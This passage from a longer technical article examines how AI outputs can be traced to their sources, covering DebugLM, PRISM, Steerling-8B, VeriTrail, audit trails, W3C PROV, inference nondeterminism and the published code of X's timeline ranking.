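A rule-based system can make that comparison without a language model. Experts write rules in a formal language, and software applies them to facts from approved databases:

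vibration(p, v) and v > 7 → replace_seal(p)

The software derives replace_seal(14) from the fact vibration(14, 7.8). The derivation lists every rule and fact used, so it is a complete trace, equivalent to the one for the database query.

In May, a research team at the U.S. Army War College (2026) proposed a system of this kind, called "axiomatic artificial intelligence". It would apply formal logic to trusted sources, such as doctrine, technical manuals, logistics databases and a unit's current picture of the battlefield, and commanders would make the decisions. The team says even the most advanced language models it tested fabricated material and mixed official doctrine with commentary, but it gives no figures.

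The article describes a concept and reports no test results for the proposed system. It treats the willingness of a software company, Onebrief, to take part as showing that the concept is technically feasible, which doesn't follow. The team acknowledges practical obstacles. Much of the data is behind "moats and drawbridges" of permissions, and the Army's command-and-control programme is currently working on targeting, not planning.

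The article leaves some harder problems unresolved. Doctrine is written in prose, so somebody has to translate it into rules, and a language model doing this can make the same kinds of mistake as when it writes a database query. Sources also conflict. Suppose one report puts an enemy unit north of a river, another puts it south, and a rule states that a unit can't be in both places. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the system needs a further rule about which report to believe. According to the article, staffs spend hours reconciling conflicting inputs, and a rule that settled such conflicts would have to replace much of their judgement.

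A vetted repository should work well for fuel stocks or part numbers, as ordinary databases already do. The proposal is much less convincing for planning documents, which the team also wants to produce this way.

### Training a model to name its source

Some researchers have tried to make language models report where their answers come from. In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues introduced source-aware training, which attaches an identifier to each training document and teaches the model to cite it. They tested the method on synthetic data.

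Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, use identifiers for whole datasets. Each dataset has a tag, which is a single token added to the model's vocabulary. The model learns from each question x and answer y in two modes. In standard mode it learns to produce y. In debug mode a special marker precedes the question, and the model learns to produce y followed by the tag. The training loss combines the two:

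L = L_standard + β·L_debug,

where β sets how much weight the tags get. Users normally see only the answer, and a developer who adds the marker also gets the tag.

Mo and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B on five datasets, including medical conversations, questions about common misconceptions, and examples of harmful requests. They then tested whether the models named the right dataset for questions that were not in the training data. The table gives the average over the five datasets.

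| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Word search (BM25) | 58% | 57% |
| Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | 94% | 94% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98% | 99% |
| DebugLM | 96% | 96% |

The classifier had no part in producing the answers, yet it named the dataset more often than DebugLM, which produced them. This is a reason to doubt what DebugLM's score means. The datasets are evidently easy to tell apart, so a model can score well by recognising the kind of question it has received.

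The answer key has the same weakness, because a tag counts as correct if it names the dataset that the test question belongs to, whatever produced the answer. Both models had learned from enormous amounts of untagged text before the experiment, so Llama could answer a medical question using web text from that earlier training and still be marked correct for naming the medical dataset.

Mo and colleagues reply with a second test, for which they turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter. DebugLM still named the right dataset in most cases, while the accuracy of the other methods fell sharply. Mo and colleagues conclude that the model has learned real links between knowledge and source. But the other methods classify the model's responses, and a single letter gives them almost no information, whereas DebugLM also has the question in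 its context.

Developers can also use the tags to switch off a source. When a dataset's tag comes before the question, the model refuses almost every question belonging to that dataset and almost no others. This is useful for containing a bad dataset without retraining. The refusals aren't independent evidence for the trace, because Mo and colleagues trained the model to refuse whenever the tag matches the question's dataset. A causal test would be to remove a dataset, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears.

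Pang and colleagues describe attribution by built-in markers as "deterministic". That description doesn't fit DebugLM, because its model generates the tag like any other token and can therefore generate the wrong one.

A tag also identifies a dataset but not the specific example within it. Mo and colleagues chose this level because developers usually inspect, reweight or remove whole datasets, and complex behaviour rarely comes from one example. If the maintenance assistant tagged its 30-day deadline with "maintenance notices", the developer would know which dataset to search but not which of the 50,000 notices to read. Developers have to assign the tags before training and train on extra copies of the data, but the resulting models performed about as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks.

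### Predictions built from prototypes

Other researchers change the model itself so that identifiable parts produce each prediction. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, call their design PRISM. Its early layers are those of an ordinary language model, which turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, z. PRISM compares z with a bank of learned prototypes, keeps the few most similar ones, and uses them to rebuild z as closely as it can. A residual, r, holds whatever the prototypes fail to capture. The scores for the next token are then

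scores = W·r + Σ aᵢ·(W·pᵢ),

where pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is how strongly it is active, and W is the matrix that converts a hidden state into a score for each token.

Here is an invented example for the word after "within 30".

| Part | Activation | Score for "days" | Score for "minutes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype for maintenance deadlines | 0.8 | 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.2 | 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 |
| Prototype for cooking times | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.9 |
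| Residual | – | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | – | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Because its score is 2 higher, "days" is about seven times as probable as "minutes". Without the maintenance prototype, "days" would score 0.8 and "minutes" 1.2, so "minutes" would be more probable. A developer can see this from the table before removing the prototype, which nobody can do with an ordinary model.

The sum is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever is left over, so it would be exact even if the prototypes were random numbers. The explanation is good only to the extent that the prototypes are meaningful and the residual is small.

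PRISM's training penalises a large residual and pulls prototypes and real text towards each other. In the larger models, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest piece of text was at least 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. But a prototype is the centre of a cluster, not a training example. Ley and colleagues decided against tying each prototype to a single example because a passage has only one next word, while a model has to learn the range of words that could follow.

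Suppressing a prototype confirms that it contributed to the output, but not that the training passages around it did, since every batch of training data helped shape the prototype and the layers that activate it. Ley and colleagues still estimate the influence of training examples with influence functions, but they calculate them on the prototypes, which is about 500 times faster than standard methods using the same amount of memory.

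Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models of matching size, from 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. PRISM's average accuracy was either higher or at most 2.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also removed unwanted behaviours by suppressing prototypes, with no measurable loss in the quality of the text. The models were small by current standards and were trained on at most 50 billion tokens.

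### Steerling-8B

Three of the four researchers behind PRISM have ties to Guide Labs, which makes much larger claims for a bigger model. Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls this model the first interpretable one that can trace any token to the prompt, to concepts a person can understand and to its training data. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) promises to trace a harmful output to the "specific training documents that shaped it". Adebayo's *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), an essay the company's chief executive revised in March 2026, credits the model with "full training data traceability".

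The company's own technical report from August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), claims much less. By training data attribution it means finding training passages that resemble the output, and it states: "We do not claim training influence". The search works in four steps:

1. Software splits the output into chunks of text.
2. Steerling processes each chunk, and the software averages the model's internal activity into one list of numbers.
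3. A small network converts this list into the format of a different model, which had already processed all 11 billion chunks of the training data.
4. An index returns the training chunks with the most similar numbers.

According to the report, similarity is meaningful if the search uses the same representation as the model's predictions. Steerling's index comes from another model, so by that standard the design doesn't guarantee meaningful similarity. In the one accuracy test of the index, the top ten results included the right chunk 96.8% of the time. But the queries were chunks already in the index, so the test didn't check the conversion from Steerling's output.

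Passages that resemble an output can help a reader substantiate it, but resemblance is a poor indicator of which passages influenced the output. Chang and colleagues found this when they compared a search by meaning with a method that estimates influence.

Steerling's account of its concepts is more substantial. The design splits the hidden state into about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns, and a residual. Each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly, as in PRISM. After the main training stages, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total contributions, but this includes the unlabelled concepts, so it isn't the share that a person could read.

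On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6, compared with a mean of 57.8 for six open models of similar size. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 45.4 for five such models. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so these gaps can't be attributed to Steerling's design alone. To measure the design's effect, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concepts. It found that the concepts reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction didn't grow with scale.

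### What happens when someone changes the concepts

If a concept produces part of an output, changing it should change the output in a predictable way. Guide Labs tested this by strengthening 72 randomly chosen concepts and having a language model judge the text. The exact arithmetic was not enough to make the concepts work as controls. At first, about a third never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. After the researchers trained the model specifically to respond, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

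In an outside test, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling to spot emergencies in descriptions of patients. The model missed 85 of the 132 dangerous cases that physicians had written. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of danger.

| Intervention | Missed cases corrected | Correct detections lost | Cases caught afterwards |
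|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 of 132 |
| Danger concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 39 of 132 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 44 of 132 |

The difference between danger concepts and random ones was not statistically significant. Oddly, the most successful setting for the danger concepts was to switch them off, which one would expect to make the model miss more emergencies. The concepts clearly affected the output, but their labels didn't predict how.

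The test covers only one difficult task and may be unfair to Steerling. The version Guide Labs released in February was a base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions, and Basu and colleagues scored its answers by searching for keywords. They also set the concepts' values directly, while the method in the August report adds a concept's direction to several layers. Even so, a hospital couldn't rely on these labels to correct the model's mistakes.

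Neither test examined the training passages that Steerling retrieves. Guide Labs could test them on a small scale by training the model further on a new dataset, then repeating that training without the passages it retrieves for a particular output.

### Whether these models are "fully traceable"

If a trace is complete, running the recorded operation on the identified source data reproduces the output. Database queries and rule-based derivations pass this test. Copied quotations pass only in part, because copying the passage again reproduces the words but not the choice of passage.

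PRISM and Steerling come close to meeting this definition only in their last step. If the residual is small, the active prototypes or concepts are often enough to reproduce the token. But these are parts of the model, not source data, and they are as hard to trace back to the training text as the parts of any other network. The passages that Steerling retrieves aren't enough to reproduce its output, since a model trained on ten similar paragraphs couldn't write a sentence. The claim of "full training data traceability" is therefore wrong by this definition, and the company's technical report contains no defense of it.

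The developers' better argument doesn't depend on the word "full". Methods that analyse a finished model can give different explanations for models that perform equally well. Guide Labs instead fixes its list of labelled concepts before training, and every prediction passes through the part of the model that contains them. That part makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters and would be under 1% of a much larger model. All four of the company's measures of interpretability improved as it used more computation. The report also promises answers only to particular questions about the model and says the method doesn't make the whole network understandable.

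That is a reasonable case for building such models. If the maintenance assistant had a prototype for maintenance deadlines, a developer could reduce the prototype's influence to try to stop the assistant from inventing deadlines, and check within minutes whether that worked. An auditor who asks which documents taught the assistant to write "within 30 days" would get a list of similar maintenance notices, but no evidence that leaving them out of the training data would have changed what the assistant wrote.

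## Following information through several processing steps

Many AI systems reach an answer in several steps. One model call summarises a document, another combines the summaries, and a third writes the answer. The last call receives mostly model-written text, so an unsupported sentence in an early summary becomes a source for every later step.

Suppose the factory's maintenance assistant now writes a weekly report on all the pumps. It first summarises each pump's file. Pump 14's file contains the manual page and the sensor readings, and the assistant summarises it as "Pump 14 is above the vibration limit. Its seal needs replacing within 30 days." The assistant then combines the summaries into a report. For pump 14, it writes "Replace the seal on pump 14 within 30 days" and cites the summary.

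An entailment check of that line against its cited source, the summary, correctly passes because the summary contains the deadline. Checking the report against the manual page and the readings would show that neither supports the deadline, but it wouldn't show which step introduced it. An engineer can find that step by reading the summary when there are only two documents, but nobody will do this for a thousand documents and several layers of summaries.

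### How errors change between steps

Later steps can also make an error harder to recognise. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example in which a model misreports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. A second model calculates a rise of 8.3% from the wrong figure, and a third attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. A fourth reviews the text without seeing the company's filings and approves it because it is consistent. The 8.3% isn't in any filing, so a checker can't look it up and has to redo the calculation.

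Singh and Pawar tested a chain of this kind by altering 346 figures right after the first step. GPT-4o, working without the filings, caught 72.0% of the altered figures in the first model's output but 50.9% in the final report. An automatic comparison with the correct figures caught 91.9% in the first model's output and 67.1% in the final report.

They then compared checks at different points in the chain. When software checked the figures after every step, 16.2% of the errors survived in the final report, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 60.7% with no check. They conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether a system checks at all. But the final check could not do well in this comparison, because it could only detect errors and no later step could correct them. In practice, someone could hold back a report that fails the check.

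The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%, which is the better argument for checking early. But these checks compared numbers with known reference values, so they would have helped little with an invented deadline.

Errors don't always persist through a chain of models. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which up to three models successively revised an answer. In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each model received the original question and all earlier answers, while Singh and Pawar's models received only the previous output, which may explain the different results. The hallucination score depends partly on how similar a claim is in meaning to known facts, which is a poor way to detect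 wrong numbers.

### VeriTrail's walk back from the answer

*VeriTrail*, by the Microsoft researchers Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), introduced a method for finding where an unsupported claim entered such a process. It represents the process as a graph in which each node is a piece of text. An arrow from one node to another means that the first text was part of the input to the step that produced the second. Each node also has a stage number, starting at 1 for source texts. This is a graph for the pump report, with a workshop calendar added.

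| Node | Stage | Text | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Manual page | – |
| 2 | 1 | Sensor readings | – |
| 3 | 1 | Workshop calendar | – |
| 4 | 2 | Summary of pump 14's file | 1, 2 |
| 5 | 2 | Summary of the calendar | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | Weekly report | 4, 5 |

VeriTrail splits the final output into self-contained claims and checks each one separately. It starts with the texts that fed directly into the final output and works back towards the sources, repeating three operations:

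1. Software numbers every sentence in the texts under examination. A language model picks the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The software discards any number that matches no sentence, so the selected evidence can't contain invented quotations.
2. A language model judges from this evidence whether the claim is fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. If there is no evidence, the verdict is "not fully supported".
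3. After "fully supported" or "inconclusive", VeriTrail moves back to the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it moves back to the inputs of all the texts it has just checked, in case the selection missed something.

VeriTrail stops when it has nothing further back to check, or after q consecutive verdicts of "not fully supported", where the user chooses q. If it never finds evidence in a source text, the final verdict is "not fully supported".

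For the claim that pump 14 needs a new seal within 30 days, VeriTrail first checks nodes 4 and 5, finds the deadline in node 4 and rates the claim fully supported. In the second round, it checks nodes 1 and 2, which contain the limit and the reading but no deadline, so the verdict changes to "not fully supported". VeriTrail then reports the stage of the texts that supplied the evidence in the last round where the claim was fully supported, which here is stage 2, the summary. If the first q rounds all fail, it places the error in the final output.

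For a supported claim, such as pump 14 being above the limit, VeriTrail returns a path of sentences from the report's inputs back to the manual page and the readings. A reader can learn more from this path than from the verdict. In an example from Microsoft's blog post *VeriTrail*, an answer mentions legislative efforts in the US to address the high cost of diabetes supplies. VeriTrail rated this fully supported and traced it through three intermediate texts to a remark about a bill in North Carolina to cap insulin prices. Along the way, one state's bill about one drug had become a national effort covering a whole class of products, so a reader who sees the path may well disagree with the verdict.

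### VeriTrail's scores and cost

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about the news. The book summaries came from a model that summarised chunks of text and then summarised the summaries. The news answers came from GraphRAG, which extracts entities and relationships from articles, groups them, writes a report on each group and answers from the reports. With 1,479 articles, the graph for a single answer had about 114,000 nodes on average. Human labellers judged that 14% of the book claims and 26% of the news claims were not fully supported.

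The competing methods compared each claim directly with the source texts. RAG retrieved the 15 most similar passages, a version of MiniCheck tested large chunks, and two models with very long contexts received the whole book or as many of the articles as would fit. VeriTrail and RAG both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Method | Unsupported claims caught (books) | Unsupported claims caught (news) | Flags that were correct (books) | Flags that were correct (news) |
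|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 86.5% | 89.8% | 44.1% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 70.8% | 55.9% | 75.6% | 84.5% |
| RAG | 69.8% | 57.5% | 39.6% | 66.4% |
| MiniCheck | 60.4% | 43.3% | 29.9% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.2% | 70.1% | 33.7% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 17.7% | 29.1% | 68.0% | 60.7% |

With q = 1, VeriTrail caught most of the unsupported claims, but more than half of its flags on the book dataset were false. With q = 3, most of its flags were right, but it missed 44% of the unsupported news claims, about as many as RAG did. VeriTrail still had the best overall scores on both datasets. The labels are also uncertain, since annotators often disagreed about the news claims (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

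The walk through the graph explains only part of the gain. When Metropolitansky and Larson kept the walk but selected evidence by similarity, as RAG does, the advantage over RAG mostly disappeared on the books and shrank on the news. They attribute most of the improvement on the books to the language model's selection of evidence.

Checking a news claim with VeriTrail cost $1.22 with q = 1 and $2.12 with q = 3. Answers averaged 28 claims, so checking one answer cost about $34 or $59, compared with about $1 for RAG and $67 for human annotators. Using a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3, reduced the cost to about $3 per answer, which is probably still more than most weekly reports cost to produce.

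### Where the error really entered

In the book summaries, VeriTrail placed 47% of the errors in the second layer of summaries. In the news answers, it placed 41% of them in GraphRAG's group reports. Different versions of VeriTrail gave similar distributions, but Metropolitansky and Larson had no human labels for the stage at which each error entered, so it is unknown how often VeriTrail identifies the correct stage.

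A separate benchmark suggests that finding the step where an error began is difficult. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 runs by AI agents, systems in which a model plans and uses tools over several steps. For each run with a false answer, people identified the earliest step whose correction would have made the answer right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 13 models tested, found that step 41.1% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy was 40.3% on runs of up to five steps but 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. The researchers deliberately made the benchmark hard by leaving out runs on which four models agreed, and newer models may do better. None of the models used VeriTrail's method, so the figures don't measure it.

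Even a correct stage label would not establish what caused an error. The arrows in VeriTrail's graph record which texts were actually used as input, such as the summary used for the report. But VeriTrail picks a path through the graph by judging which texts support the claim. If the model strongly tended to add 30-day deadlines, it might have put one in the report whatever the summary contained, and VeriTrail would still place the error in the summary. Microsoft's blog post is careful on this point, describing the path as helping users understand how an output "may have been derived" and the stage as where unsupported content "was likely introduced".

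To test whether the summary is the cause, an engineer can delete "within 30 days" from it and run the last step again, as in the test with the edited manual page. If the deadline stays in the report, correcting the summary won't be enough.

### What to record

The engineer can only do this if someone has saved the summary. Metropolitansky and Larson had to regenerate the higher layers of their book summaries, and could trace only the new versions, because the creators of the original dataset hadn't kept all the intermediate summaries.

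*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists what an organisation needs to know when it investigates a harmful output, including the model version, the prompt templates, the settings for picking tokens, and the configuration of search and tools. The record of a single run also has to include the texts themselves. For the step that summarised pump 14's file, the record would contain the following.

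| Item | In the pump example | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | All instructions and documents, exactly as sent | An instruction to add a due date would explain the deadline. |
| Retrieved text and its version | The manual page and its revision number | The manufacturer may change the limit later. |
| Tool calls and results | The query to the sensor table and the result, 7.8 mm/s | The factory may overwrite the table every night. |
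| Model version | The exact release, not only the product name | Another release may not invent deadlines. |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed and maximum length | They affect which tokens the software picks. |
| Output and links | The summary, the inputs it came from and the report that used it | Without links, the record is a pile of unconnected texts. |

Someone could alter the record after an accident, so Ojewale and colleagues store a hash with each entry. The hash is a short code computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so an outside party should keep a copy of the latest one. *ContextNest* (2026) applies a similar idea to the documents an AI system receives, recording who wrote them and whether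 anyone has tampered with them since.

To protect privacy, the demonstration software by Ojewale and colleagues logs hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that a prompt stored elsewhere is the original, but nobody can use it to reconstruct or rerun the prompt. A hospital or bank that wants to investigate individual outputs therefore has to keep the sensitive text somewhere, with strict limits on access.

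Even a perfect log has the same limit as VeriTrail's graph. Ojewale and colleagues state that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another.

### A shared vocabulary for records

If the search system, the model provider and the factory each keep records in a different format, someone has to piece them together after an incident. W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the organisation that develops web standards, provides common terms. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. The pump report could have this record, in simplified notation:

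```
used(summarise_14, manual_page)
used(summarise_14, sensor_readings)
wasGeneratedBy(summary_14, summarise_14)
used(write_report, summary_14)
wasGeneratedBy(report, write_report)
wasAssociatedWith(write_report, assistant)
actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, engineer)
```

Software can follow these lines backwards from the report to the manual page, much as VeriTrail follows its arrows. But the record connects whole documents, so it doesn't show where the deadline came from. Each claim would have to be a separate entity for the record to show that.

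The standard is also older than language-model agents. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to cover these agents. It argues that earlier extensions for software agents lack the central concepts of today's systems and don't show how agents relate to the wider workflow.

The `used` relation records only that a text went into a step, so support must be recorded separately. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines nine relations for agent records and distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that influenced it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. The survey uses the term "attributable hallucination" for content with a recorded derivation but no recorded support. The 30-day deadline in the weekly report fits this description because it comes from the summary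 but neither source document supports it.

A person or a model must still judge whether a source supports a claim before that support can be recorded. Software can automatically log that the summary was in the prompt, but an entry stating that the manual page supports the deadline is only as reliable as the checker that wrote it. Wang and colleagues also found that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain of records, and that few systems have any reported protection against tampering.

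### Running the process again

Replaying a language model call, the equivalent of rerunning a database query, means sending the recorded prompt to the same model with the same settings. The replay should use the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again. Otherwise the sensor table would return today's reading, and an agent that orders parts would order a second seal.

Random token choice makes an output harder to trace, but setting the temperature to zero removes it. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours probable tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. The same prompt should then always produce the same output, but in practice it often doesn't.

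The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of such additions, and their order can change between runs. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

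The order changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the sums. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, demonstrated the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

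He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. That slowdown is reasonable for an investigation, though perhaps not for every request. The fix doesn't guarantee the same output on a different type of chip, so a record meant for exact replay should include the hardware and software versions.

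Exact replay makes the engineer's test of the summary easier to interpret. If the unedited summary always gives the same report, any change after deleting "within 30 days" must come from the deletion. The change could still be an accident of wording, since any small edit can affect which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Trying a few harmless edits as well would show how easily the report changes.

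A factory that uses a model hosted on the provider's computers controls very little of this. It can't choose which other requests share a batch with its own. Ojewale and colleagues point out that providers may also patch or retrain a model after a customer has deployed it. If the provider does this without changing the model's name, the factory's record no longer identifies the weights that produced the report. If the provider retires the model, nobody outside the provider can run it again.

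The saved texts remain useful in that case, because VeriTrail needs only the texts and the links between them. But the engineer can no longer test what caused the deadline to appear in the output, because deleting it from the summary and running the provider's current model would show only how that model behaves. A factory that expects to need such tests can use an open-weight model and store a copy of the weights and software with its records.

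## The case for traceability as a property of the whole system

Suppose the factory has kept the model's weights and every text that its maintenance assistant processed. The assistant finds a reading of 7.8 mm/s for pump 14 and advises a new seal. A planner approves the job and a technician replaces the seal, but the old one was in perfect condition. The sensor on pump 14 had worked loose, and the pump had never vibrated at more than 5.2 mm/s. The planner had also postponed an inspection of pump 12 to free the technician for the job, and pump 12 has since sprung a leak.

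The model's weights explain very little of this error. The assistant correctly compared the reading it received with the manual's limit of 7 mm/s. The error began with a loose sensor, and it led to a repair because the planner's screen showed the advice without the reading it was based on.

Traceability is the capacity of a system to let others reconstruct which data, components, settings and people led to an outcome. The argument for building it into the whole system has five steps:

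1. An outcome depends on the data, the model, the retrieved documents, the interface and the people who act on the output.
2. A change in any of these can change the outcome while the weights stay the same. With a reading of 5.2 or a more informative screen, the same model would not have led to a new seal.
3. The same weights are therefore compatible with many different histories, and nobody can tell from the weights which one occurred.
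4. Many of the missing facts don't last. The factory overwrites its sensor table, the software vendor redesigns the screen, and the planner forgets the job.
5. Anyone who wants to reconstruct an outcome later must therefore arrange for records beforehand, in every part of the system that could have changed it.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The conclusion that records are necessary for reconstructing an outcome is also fairly modest, since it doesn't imply that they are enough.

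Separate records need something to connect them. If the sensor system calls a pump P-14, the assistant calls it "pump 14" and the workshop uses a job number, an investigator has three logs and no way to join them. Gaps in the records also add up. If five components each keep a usable record 95% of the time, and the gaps are independent, all five records exist for only 77% of outcomes.

### Questions about a wrong repair

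An investigator who looks into the needless repair will want records from several organisations.

| Question | Record that would answer it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the assistant advise a new seal? | The full prompt, with the manual page and the reading | Factory |
| Was the reading right? | The sensor's calibration and inspection history | Sensor supplier |
| Was this the version that the factory had tested? | The model version and settings, with the test report | Model provider and factory |
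| What did the planner see? | A saved copy of the screen | Software vendor |
| Who approved the job, and why? | The approval, with a name, time and reason | Factory |
| Was the assistant meant to schedule repairs? | The document that defines its purpose, and later changes to it | Management |
| What else depended on the reading? | Links from the reading to other jobs and orders | Factory and parts supplier |

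The question about the assistant's purpose comes from Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the broadest version of the argument. Kroll compared AI principles and policy documents from around the world and derived software requirements from them. In his account, traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour.

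The assistant's purpose could easily be the most important part of the pump case. If the factory introduced the assistant to answer engineers' questions and a manager later connected it to the repair schedule, every component may have worked as its developers intended. The mistake would then be the manager's decision to use the assistant for a job nobody had tested it on, which a log of prompts and outputs wouldn't show.

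Singh and colleagues start from the flow of data. Their term "decision provenance" covers the inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its later effects. They focus mainly on chains where one organisation's output becomes another's input, because people usually lose sight of the data at the boundary. In one of their examples, a faulty sensor causes disruption so far away that nobody would think to connect the two. In the factory, an investigator would find the leak at pump 12 by following the reading forwards, but would miss it by only working backwards from the needless seal.

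They also point out that the law often requires information about who was involved, roughly what a system does with data, and what risks come with using it, rather than about a model's internal workings. Records can protect people as well as implicate them, for instance by showing that the planner followed the factory's procedure. Software can also act on records before anything goes wrong. With access to the calibration history, the assistant could have rejected a reading from a sensor overdue for inspection.

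### Records of human decisions

Model cards and similar documents describe a model at one point in time, and engineers' logs usually leave out who approved a change. Ojewale and colleagues propose audit trails that record technical events and human decisions in a single sequence.

Their design has three layers. In the first, small pieces of software attached to training, deployment and monitoring tools record relevant events. People add entries for approvals, exceptions to the usual rules, and formal statements such as confirmation that the organisation has a licence for its data. An approval names the person responsible, the reason, the model or dataset concerned and any conditions. The second layer stores the entries in a form that reveals tampering. The third lets an auditor filter the entries by model, dataset or deployment to reconstruct a timeline or compare two versions. An industry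 could add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before every deployment.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical bank. A customer follows a chatbot's mortgage advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the product unsuitable. The trail would show which version of the chatbot was running, what instructions and settings it had, which customers could use it and who had approved their access. The bank would still have to interview staff and examine the conversation to find out why this customer got bad advice.

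As a demonstration, they wrote a small open-source library that connects to common software for training and serving models with a few lines of code. This is decent evidence that adding such a trail to some systems takes little work. But the researchers did not try it in a real investigation, so their work does not show whether a trail helps investigators find the right answer more often or sooner.

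### Tracing a post through X's code

The social network X is a harder test because the company did not help the people trying to trace it. X has published about 615,000 lines of the code that selects posts for its For You timeline. When it first released code in 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that outsiders could determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) reported how much they could trace using the September 2025 version.

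Reading all that code isn't realistic, so they worked backwards from the assembled timeline. They listed the components that X described as live or new, followed the code from the timeline to each one, and discarded anything the timeline's pipeline never reached. They then traced every remaining signal to whatever produced it. Where running code depended on something missing from the release, they recorded a dead end. They found 13 dead ends and sorted them by how much the release reveals about each.

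| Class | What the release contains | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | Formula that scales an account's reputation score | 0 |
| II | The logic, but not the values in use | Weights for likes, replies and other reactions | 3 |
| III | Only the call to an outside service or model | Main ranking model | 6 |
| IV | Only a name | List of "evergreen" posts, which get extra ways to reach users | 4 |

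Suppose a paying subscriber writes a reply, and the system considers it for somebody who doesn't follow the subscriber. The reply is one of about 1,700 candidates. A fixed rule removes posts older than 48 hours, and anyone can check that rule in the code. A ranking model outside the release then predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the reader will like the post or answer it. The score is the weighted sum

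score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅,

where each p is a predicted probability and each w is the weight for that reaction. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56% of the original score. These are default values that X can override.

The weights have default values too, and all of them are zero. If X used those, every post would have the same score. The actual weights are secret, and they can change which post ranks first. For example, suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives post B 5% and 3%. With equal weights, A scores higher, 0.11 to 0.08. X's 2023 documentation gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and with those weights B scores higher, 0.86 to 0.37. Without the weights, an auditor who had all the code and every predicted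 probability still couldn't tell which post came first.

Another gap involves Grok, the language model that X uses. X can set its filters to remove posts that Grok labels as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The filter code is public, but the release doesn't define "spam". This setting is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X has turned it on.

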